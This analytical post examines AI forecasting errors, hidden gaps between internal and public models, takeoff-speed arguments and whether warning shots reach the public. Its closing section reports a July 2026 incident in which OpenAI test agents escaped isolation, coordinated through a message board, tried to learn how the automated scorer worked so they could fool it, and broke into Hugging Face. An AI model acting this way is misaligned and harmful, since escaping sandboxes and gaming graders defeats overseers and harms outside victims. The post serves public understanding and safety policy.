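These forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

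The survey's respondents were enthusiasts, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this after 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the group's accuracy. The group was also sometimes too optimistic, as it was about SWE-bench Verified.

The respondents' largest benchmark error, on Cybench, came partly from misjudging what companies would publish. Many thought companies would hesitate to release high scores, because a model that does well at hacking contests invites scrutiny, but companies released them anyway. Anyone who forecasts a public score has to predict what developers will reveal as well as what their models can do.

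The respondents also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The real figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. The old data therefore account for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error, and the rest came from expecting too little growth.

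Outsiders could be about as overoptimistic as company leaders. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a future of extremely fast AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At those rates, something the scenario placed six months away would take eight or nine months, which is within Todd's range of six to 18 months for company leaders.

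### The record from 2021 to 2023

Forecasters underestimated language models even before ChatGPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores language models would reach by June 2022. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

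Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH, and his impression was that most of his colleagues expected less than he did. He forecast the scores for July 2023 after a year of surprising public results that he could learn from. This time the scores fell close to the middle of his predictions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles.

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, their clearest failure was on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three language benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

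Superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group across all 38 settled questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Both groups expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity. Scepticism about new technology would have improved their forecasts on those questions, but it made superforecasters much less accurate on AI.

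### GPT-4, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

GPT-4 is the clearest case of surprise caused by hidden information. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and here the text was internal computer code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, with thousands of times less computing power, and fitted a curve to their results:

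$$L(C)=aC^b+c$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the computing power, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Because $b$ is negative, loss falls as computing power grows, but never below $c$. If $b$ were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times more computing power would cut the part of the loss above $c$ by 37%. OpenAI's prediction was highly accurate.

Staff therefore had a forecast much like Fermi's for his pile, though less complete, because they couldn't tell from the loss which exams a model would pass or what programs it could write. Outsiders had neither the forecast nor the model until March 2023. When AI Impacts surveyed experts in mid-2022, GPT-4 was probably close to the end of its pretraining. The experts still thought AI was years away from writing a school history essay or answering simple factual questions better than an expert.

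ChatGPT surprised the public mostly with technology that was already available. When OpenAI launched it in November 2022, journalists called it "breathtaking" and "dazzling". But developers could already pay to use similar language models, and some people had been talking to chatbots built on them. ChatGPT put the technology in a free, simple product, and millions of people tried it for the first time.

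The public was also late to notice DeepSeek. Its V3 model drew little notice outside the field in late December 2024. American technology shares did not fall sharply over DeepSeek's R1 until 27 January, a week after the model became available to download. People who had followed the company's earlier releases already knew it was close behind its American rivals.

Insiders misjudged both events too. Buck and Anders write that the reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who had worked on it. OpenAI's staff knew more about the model than anyone else, but its popularity depended on the public's response, which nobody had inside information about. V3 was also much better than most people had expected, including employees of American AI companies, whose knowledge of their own companies' secrets didn't help them judge a rival. They couldn't see DeepSeek's work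 on V3, but they had seen its earlier models and understood the technology.

### Reports of a slowdown in late 2024

Observers can also miss a jump because they expect progress to stop. In November 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that making models larger no longer brought proportional gains. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) recounts that The Information and Bloomberg reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic, and that many articles declared that AI had hit a wall.

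OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months earlier. On 20 December it announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. It also scored around 72% on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score a year earlier had been 4.4%. Many mainstream news sites didn't mention o3 in the following weeks. In The Obsolete Newsletter, Lovely notes that the day after the announcement, the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg ran headlines suggesting a slowdown.

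Lovely had made a similar mistake in June 2024, when he predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint. He later withdrew the claim. He thinks most people missed the progress because they had no use for it. Few people need help with graduate-level science, but anyone could see that a chatbot still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

The reports may have been right that larger models were bringing smaller gains. But if reasoning models were improving quickly at the same time, outsiders who heard only about larger models ended up with a worse understanding of AI as a whole. One of Lovely's readers doubted even the claim about larger models. New computing sites take one to two years to lead to better models, the reader argued, so it was too early to say that larger models had stopped bringing worthwhile gains.

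### How much secrecy can explain

A forecast whose only flaw is old information will be late by the length of the lag, which was about seven months for GPT-4 and ten for o1. The lag can therefore explain an error of months, but not one of several years.

Secrecy could fully explain at most two of the five errors in the first table. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more than three years too late, the experts' LiveCodeBench Pro forecast about five years, and the AI researchers' mathematics forecast about 28 years. The revenue and time-horizon errors were only a matter of months, and even the time-horizon error owed little to secrecy. The 3.1-hour result came from Claude Mythos Preview, whose benchmark scores had been public for 13 days when the survey opened. Donahue had already used them to forecast its ordinary time horizon.

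Hidden information can cause larger forecasting errors if it concerns a new method, because a new method can change the rate of progress. Someone who knew about OpenAI's early work on reasoning models in 2023 might have foreseen that progress would speed up in 2024. Not knowing about that work could excuse some errors in forecasts made before September 2024. But o1 was public by the time the AI researchers answered their survey that December, and the LEAP forecasts came later.

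Todd says he misread public evidence. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how much a model has to improve to gain a few points when its score is very low. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, with a slope of one, going from 2% to 4% takes a capability gain of 0.71 units, which is close to the 0.81 needed to go from 10% to 20% and far more than the 0.20 needed to go from 10% to 12%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

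Inattention probably explains more of the public's surprise than of the experts'. LEAP surveyed the same people twice between summer 2025 and spring 2026, asking them to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters raised their average answer by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20, and the public by only 0.07, though all three groups could have read the same news. The public may instead have noticed the progress but doubted that it would change much.

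Following AI closely isn't enough to predict its progress without a good way to turn evidence into a forecast. In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple rule that used only public data and extended the current trend. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so the result is weaker evidence about AI than about forecasting in general.

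## What this means for arguments about takeoff speed

People on both sides of the debate about takeoff speed cite past AI progress. Some see sudden advances as a sign that more will follow, while others see smooth charts as a sign that even the largest changes will be gradual. They often mean different things by continuity. Progress can be continuous over time, relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, or in what the public sees, and it can be continuous in any one of these senses without being continuous in the others.

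### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that it is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. That version would already transform the economy, so the extremely powerful one would arrive in a world that was already changing almost as fast as the new AI could change it.

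In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast by past standards. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

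This definition concerns continuity over time and measures AI by its effect on the economy. Suppose a company improves its AI smoothly for three years, from a useful assistant to a system that could run most businesses, but sells only the assistant until the last day. Every intermediate system exists, as Christiano predicts, but nobody outside the company uses them. The economy might then double within a year without a four-year doubling first, so the takeoff would count as fast even though the technology improved smoothly.

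Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on developers selling the intermediate systems and on customers having time to adopt them. If AI goes from moderately useful to superhuman in two or three years, even open and steady progress could fail his test.

### Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, expects a more abrupt takeoff. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises his idea of an intelligence explosion as a process in which effort to improve intelligence makes further effort of the same kind more productive.

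Yudkowsky has compared this process to Fermi's chain reaction. Suppose each improvement to an AI system enables it to find $k$ more. If $k$ is below one, a single improvement leads to a total of

$$1+k+k^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-k}$$

improvements, counting itself. That is 10 at $k=0.9$ and 100 at $k=0.99$. Once $k$ reaches one, the series never ends. A gradual rise in $k$ can therefore change the outcome abruptly.

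But passing the threshold doesn't by itself make growth fast. At $k=1.0006$, the value in Fermi's first working pile, the number of new improvements per round would take about 1,155 rounds to double. A round takes neutrons a fraction of a second, but if a round of AI research took a month, the doubling would take 96 years. At $k=1.5$, it would take less than two months. Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only if $k$ rises well above one or the rounds become very short.

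Yudkowsky also points to human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are built much alike, yet only humans developed science and industry, so a modest change in design may bring an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful. The historical record somewhat supports this, since none of the six trends closest to a product's main purpose had a large jump.

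Yudkowsky expects rapid change, and he expects that past some threshold, a little more effort will bring much more ability. He also thinks regulation and slow adoption could keep earlier AI from having much effect on economic output, in which case the public would get little warning from growth figures.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI. The plan assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. It explicitly does not assume a limit on how fast capabilities can improve over calendar time.

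If capability $C$ depends on inputs $I$, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\frac{dC}{dI}\cdot\frac{dI}{dt}$$

The assumption restricts only the first factor. Suppose capability rises by one point every time research effort doubles. If effort doubles once a year, capability rises by one point a year. If AI systems join the research and effort doubles every month, capability rises by 12 points a year. Shah and colleagues' assumption holds in both cases, and they think a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is plausible.

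They rely on this kind of continuity to test their methods on each generation of models and find the flaws before the next one. But if a test takes three months and research effort doubles every month, effort grows eightfold before the results arrive. They propose having AI do more of the safety work too, which helps only if that work speeds up about as much.

| Position | Over time | Relative to inputs | In what the public sees |
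|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Gradual enough for a four-year doubling first | Gradual | Gradual, if people use the intermediate systems |
| Yudkowsky | Abrupt | Abrupt past a threshold | Possibly little change until late |
| Shah and colleagues | No assumption | Roughly gradual | No assumption |

### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a near-term question on which they disagreed, but settled on whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. Christiano had also given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which neither system solved.

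If each man's forecast follows from his theory of takeoff, the result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's theory as on Christiano's. Doubling the odds would raise someone's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from one in three to one in two. Christiano had said in advance that he might update by about that much.

A smaller update seems more reasonable, because neither number follows from a theory of takeoff. A person can expect gradual progress and still underestimate its pace, as superforecasters did when they gave the same result a 2.3% chance. Google DeepMind's systems had also already finished one point short of a gold medal in 2024, which is the kind of slightly worse version that Christiano's argument predicts.

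The bet was at least about the right question, whether the capability would exist. Yudkowsky insisted on this and rejected a condition that developers publish the system before the contest. OpenAI's winning model was still months from release.

### "AI has surprised us with jumps, so expect more"

This inference assumes that the past surprises were technical jumps and that whatever caused them will still apply during takeoff. ChatGPT surprised people with technology that developers could already buy. DeepSeek surprised people who hadn't followed its earlier models, and Claude Mythos Preview's gain in general ability was partly Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's first reasoning models are better evidence, because rivals needed months to match them.

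Suppose an observer counts four surprises in three years and decides that only one was a technical jump. The record then gives reason to expect one technical jump, rather than four, every three years. It is also little help in predicting when the next one will come. AI progress could jump several times and still be smooth through the stage at which AI learns to do AI research itself.

The best reply is that surprises caused by disclosure can also recur. If companies keep their disclosure habits, the same observer should still expect four surprises every three years, and an outsider who has to respond to AI may care little whether the cause was technical. This supports a prediction about what outsiders will experience, but it isn't evidence that the technology itself will jump.

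Someone who expects a jump can also argue that the absence of past jumps can't rule one out, because AI has never before done most of its own research. That's true, but the argument then depends on the feedback loop rather than on past surprises.

### "Public trends have been smooth, so takeoff will be gradual"

The best public ECI score has followed a straight line since September 2024. This trend implies a gradual takeoff only if AI companies' best internal models stay close to the best public ones and don't start improving much faster as AI takes over more of the research.

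The gap between the internal and public frontiers could widen without any warning in the public trend. Suppose the internal frontier rises by 14 points a year and outsiders are three months behind, a gap of 3.5 points. The leading companies then stop releasing better models, while their internal progress doubles to 28 points a year. A year later the gap is 31.5 points, more than two years of progress at the old rate. Outsiders would see a plateau, and some would conclude that AI progress had stalled.

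An internal measure can also start improving faster while the public index continues at a steady pace. In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code after pretraining. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss that OpenAI had forecast for GPT-4. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until about February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

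The new slope doesn't show that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because loss has no fixed relation to what a model can do, and a test on code may miss slower progress elsewhere. The slope is also based on models spanning less than a year. But the public learned of the change up to nine months after it began, from data that only OpenAI had.

People who trust the public trend can reply that competition keeps it accurate. The public frontier depends on whichever company releases the best model, so it would fall far behind the best private models only if every leading company held back or one pulled well ahead. The index also stayed on a straight line through several generations of models from several companies. This is a good reason to expect fairly gradual progress in the near future, but a weaker one for the period when AI does most of the research, because companies would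 then have much more to gain from keeping their best models to themselves.

### A fixed lag under faster growth

Even if companies never lengthen the lag, it hides more as progress speeds up. If capability doubles every $d$ months and outsiders are $L$ months behind, insiders lead by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

| Doubling time | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
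| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

With a three-month lag, insiders lead by a factor of 1.7 when capability doubles every four months and by a factor of 8 when it doubles every month. To keep the lead at 1.7 at the faster pace, a company would have to cut its lag to about three weeks. Faster progress also makes the steps between releases larger. If a company releases a model every three months, each new one is 1.7 times as capable as the last at the slower pace and eight times as capable at the faster one, so even smooth progress would look to outsiders like a series of jumps.

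The formula works for quantities that grow by doubling, such as the time horizon. Progress on the ECI adds points instead, so doubling the pace only doubles the lead.

*Model access for third-parties* makes a similar comparison using the AI Futures model, a forecasting model by the group behind *AI 2027*. The middle columns of this table show how many times faster AI makes software research, and the last column shows the ratio of the best internal model's speedup to that of a model three months older.

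| Date in the forecast | Best internal model | Three months older | Six months older | Insiders' lead at three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | About 2 | About 1.5 | 1.4 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 | 9 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 | 20 |

The speed-up takes about six months to double in the first row, a little under a month in the second and three weeks in the third. Because the doubling time keeps shrinking, the simple formula overstates the lead at longer lags. Under the formula, doubling the lag squares the lead, so a ninefold lead at three months would become a lead of more than 80-fold at six. The forecast for February 2029 gives a 25-fold lead at six months, because growth was slower in the earlier months.

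These are forecasts, and the post marks the older models' figures for June 2028 as guesses. The advantage also belongs only to insiders at the leading company. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's public models may be better for engineering work than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, an outsider using Anthropic's product could get a larger speedup than OpenAI's own staff.

### Could research accelerate in secret?

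A company could build an AI that does much of the company's research, keep it private, and use it to build a better version while still selling an older model. Progress might be smooth inside the company, but outsiders could learn about several years of it at once.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. The most common motive, mentioned in 12 interviews, was to avoid helping competitors. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, since a chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time. One guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that rivals would distil a released model.

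A company might also fear that its government would shut the project down or take it over. Or the government itself might want secrecy, to keep a foreign state from copying the work.

The largest obstacle to holding back the best models is money. Ten interviewees thought companies would need revenue and investment too badly to do it, and one of them, a startup founder, pointed out that the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven expected governments to step in, including one who expected an FBI raid. Three thought the secret would get out through staff changing jobs, spying, or rivals making the same discoveries. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the sample wasn't random, so the interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers make than of how many researchers accept them.

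AI could weaken one obstacle by reducing the number of people who have to know. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $q$ of revealing the secret within a year, it lasts the year with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If each person independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret ($q=1\%$), 500 people have less than a 1% chance of keeping it, while 20 people have an 82% chance. A company can monitor its AI workers constantly and erase their memories, which it can't do with human staff. It would still need investors and suppliers, who would ask what the money and supplies were for.

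Outsiders might notice that a company had much more computing power than its products needed, or that it had stopped releasing better models. Two interviewees would treat a company's decision to keep its best models internal as a milestone in itself. An employee could speak out, but the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI, so the employee would probably need documents or logs to be believed. Data centres are weaker evidence, because a building full of chips looks much the same whether it serves customers or runs research.

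The faster the pace, the shorter the secrecy needed to hide a given amount of progress. Six months of secrecy hides a year of ordinary progress if the pace is twice normal, and five years if it is ten times normal.

### Has AI-driven acceleration begun?

METR's assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, though far less than in the forecasts above. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the company's current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica reports, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI by itself, less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this because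 Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI had added a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect some company's pace to be four times what it once was. Each company has had only one doubling, so Anthropic's may come from reasoning training arriving late. This fits METR's view of late 2025, but it doesn't explain what has kept Anthropic's pace up since then.

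Capability scores are slow to show whether AI is accelerating AI progress. METR (2026) calls them a lagging measure of AI's contribution, because an acceleration becomes visible only after a model has the new capabilities. Analysts then have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power. Outsiders also have to wait for the company to disclose the model.

### What OpenAI has published

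OpenAI has made some of its earlier signals public. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* reported that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had done less work in total than the humans.

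Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the amount of work agents do. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the tasks agents can't do. Those tasks limit the overall pace, and so does computing power.

The November instalment, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), added more measures, including the company's own version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help:

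| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. The median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, although some of the increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models.

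METR's time-horizon equation can turn the success rates into task lengths. If each band's midpoint is used as its task length, the length of tasks that agents finish half the time grew from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The length of tasks they finish 80% of the time grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both calculations are rough, since each curve is based on only two points. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability.

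The slow growth at 80% matches a criticism of popular forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from the ECI that the best model in September should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, but OpenAI's internal data imply about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. Naam concludes that AI is much less capable at real research than benchmarks suggest and is improving much more slowly than forecasts such as *AI 2027* predicted.

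Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of requests had no solution, even a perfect agent would succeed only 85% of the time, and a very good one could have a short 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would fall much less. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam on reliability more than on the overall pace.

Mowshowitz and Naam wrote less than two weeks apart, each with figures from inside a leading company, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Disclosing such figures removes one source of disagreement, but people still have to decide which measure matters.

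### Which curve matters for which question

The internal frontier matters for rivalry between companies or countries because a private lead helps its owner even if others don't know about it. It also determines whether one developer could gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could resist that developer. An average of public scores is nearly useless for judging this if one company has pulled ahead in private.

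Developers also have to control the models they have, including those they never release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI saw early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on it to more secure systems. The public read about this 30 days later. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A rule that restricts one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.

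For law, defence and public preparation, what observers know matters more. Legislators can't respond to a capability they haven't heard of, and a hospital can't prepare for a new kind of attack until somebody describes it. Smooth progress inside AI developers is little help if outsiders learn about it all at once. Defence also depends partly on the most advanced models developers have internally, because a spy might steal one before the public knows it exists.

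Laws can bring the two curves closer together. A rule that applies when a company releases a model will always lag by the time between the model's creation and its release, while a duty to report on internal models can apply as soon as they exist. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Naam wants Anthropic in particular to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's.

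## What this means for expecting warning shots

A common reason for optimism about AI is that gradual progress should bring warnings before a catastrophe. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, a weaker system should cause a small accident before a stronger one can cause a disaster, giving people time to prepare.

This argument holds only if an incident occurs, the developer notices it, and outsiders then hear about it, understand what it means, and act.

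Smooth growth in capability supports only the first step, by making it likely that some system will be able to cause a small accident before any system can cause a large one. Whether the developer notices the accident depends on how closely it watches its systems. Whether outsiders hear about it depends on the company's interests, the law and who else was affected. People then need evidence and expertise to understand what happened, and someone with the power to act on it must be willing to do so. Even the first step isn't certain, because a system may behave well until it is capable enough to do serious damage.

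### How often a warning gets through

Suppose AI systems cause ten incidents that could serve as warnings. For each one, the developer has a 0.5 chance of noticing, outsiders then have a 0.4 chance of hearing about it, and if they hear, they have a 0.5 chance of understanding it. These numbers are illustrative. An incident gets through all three steps with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so on average the developer notices five incidents, and outsiders hear of two and understand one. But the chance that outsiders understand none of the ten is

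$$(1-0.1)^{10}\approx 0.35$$

This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent, but real incidents often share a developer, whose habits apply to all of them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the developer publishes everything it notices and a 60% chance that it publishes nothing. Outsiders still understand one incident on average, but the chance that they understand none rises to 62%.

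| Assumption | Average number understood | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 35% |
| Developer notices only a quarter of incidents | 0.5 | 60% |
| Outsiders hear of 80% of what the developer notices | 2 | 11% |
| Outsiders hear of everything the developer notices | 2.5 | 6% |
| Developer publishes everything or nothing | 1 | 62% |

Silence is therefore weak evidence of safety. An observer who thinks ten incidents and none are equally likely should lower the probability of ten from 50% to 26% after hearing nothing they can recognise as a warning. If the developer publishes either everything or nothing, they should lower it only to 38%. If outsiders heard of everything the developer noticed, the same silence would lower it to 5%. An employee who hears of every incident the company notices can conclude far more from silence, because the chance that the company would miss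 all ten is only about 0.1%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented test of this chain is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and it meant to keep the AI agents in the test off the internet and isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

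The immediate damage was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

The table combines dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

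| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI's on-call staff, who decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have broken in, without knowing whose |
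| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI had signs of trouble about eight weeks before the public heard that its models were involved. But what one team notices may not reach the colleagues who need to know. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, which another team had seen in May.

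Even earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives about poor monitoring during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in before it understood the cause. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) described models fixated on finding the solutions to their test. Three days later, the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later came to see misalignment as the cause, meaning that the models pursued their tasks in ways nobody wanted, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party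 impact from misaligned models*.

METR's investigators took a different view of the motive. Most of the attackers seemed to want information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she had misjudged before she saw the evidence, including the number of agents and their goals. If a specialist who had read the public statements was wrong about so much, most of the public probably understood very little in July.

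The investigation had narrow terms. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they had been aware while drafting that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

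One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that if companies won't give neutral investigators full access and editorial independence, the law should require it after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to interview staff, search training data and run every model involved. METR also suggests starting with narrower inquiries that could give the public the basic facts sooner.

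### What people did about it

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It isolated the research model and tightened its monitoring. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also paused some training for two weeks. The break-in therefore led OpenAI to act, although the company concedes that some earlier signs could have led it to act sooner.

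Governments mostly responded by demanding information. Fifteen states jointly called for transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California went further and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

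The suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

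Part of the industry instead responded by supporting open models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that within a week, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source AI for cyber defence, and that many of them urged the US government not to ban open-weight models. Hugging Face had its own reason to value such models, because its staff had used one to analyse the attack after the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked their requests.

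### Would the public have heard if nobody outside had been hit?

Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its internal systems. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised that the two incidents were the same, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

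OpenAI would therefore probably have discovered its agents' behaviour without help, and it would have contacted Hugging Face anyway. It is less clear whether it would have told the public. The message board, the June alert and the July outage affected, or seemed to affect, only OpenAI's systems, and the public learned of them in August as part of the explanation of the Hugging Face incident. A similar event confined to OpenAI might have stayed private much longer.

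California's figures support this. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. That is at most about a third, a little below the 0.4 in the example. However, the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure to disclose during the period they cover, so the share may be lower at other times.

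People who think long concealment is unlikely can point to affected third parties, leaks and rivals as ways for news to get out. The Hugging Face case involved all three to some extent. The victim went public first, employees later described their ignored warnings to reporters, and OpenAI's announcement led a rival to check its own records.

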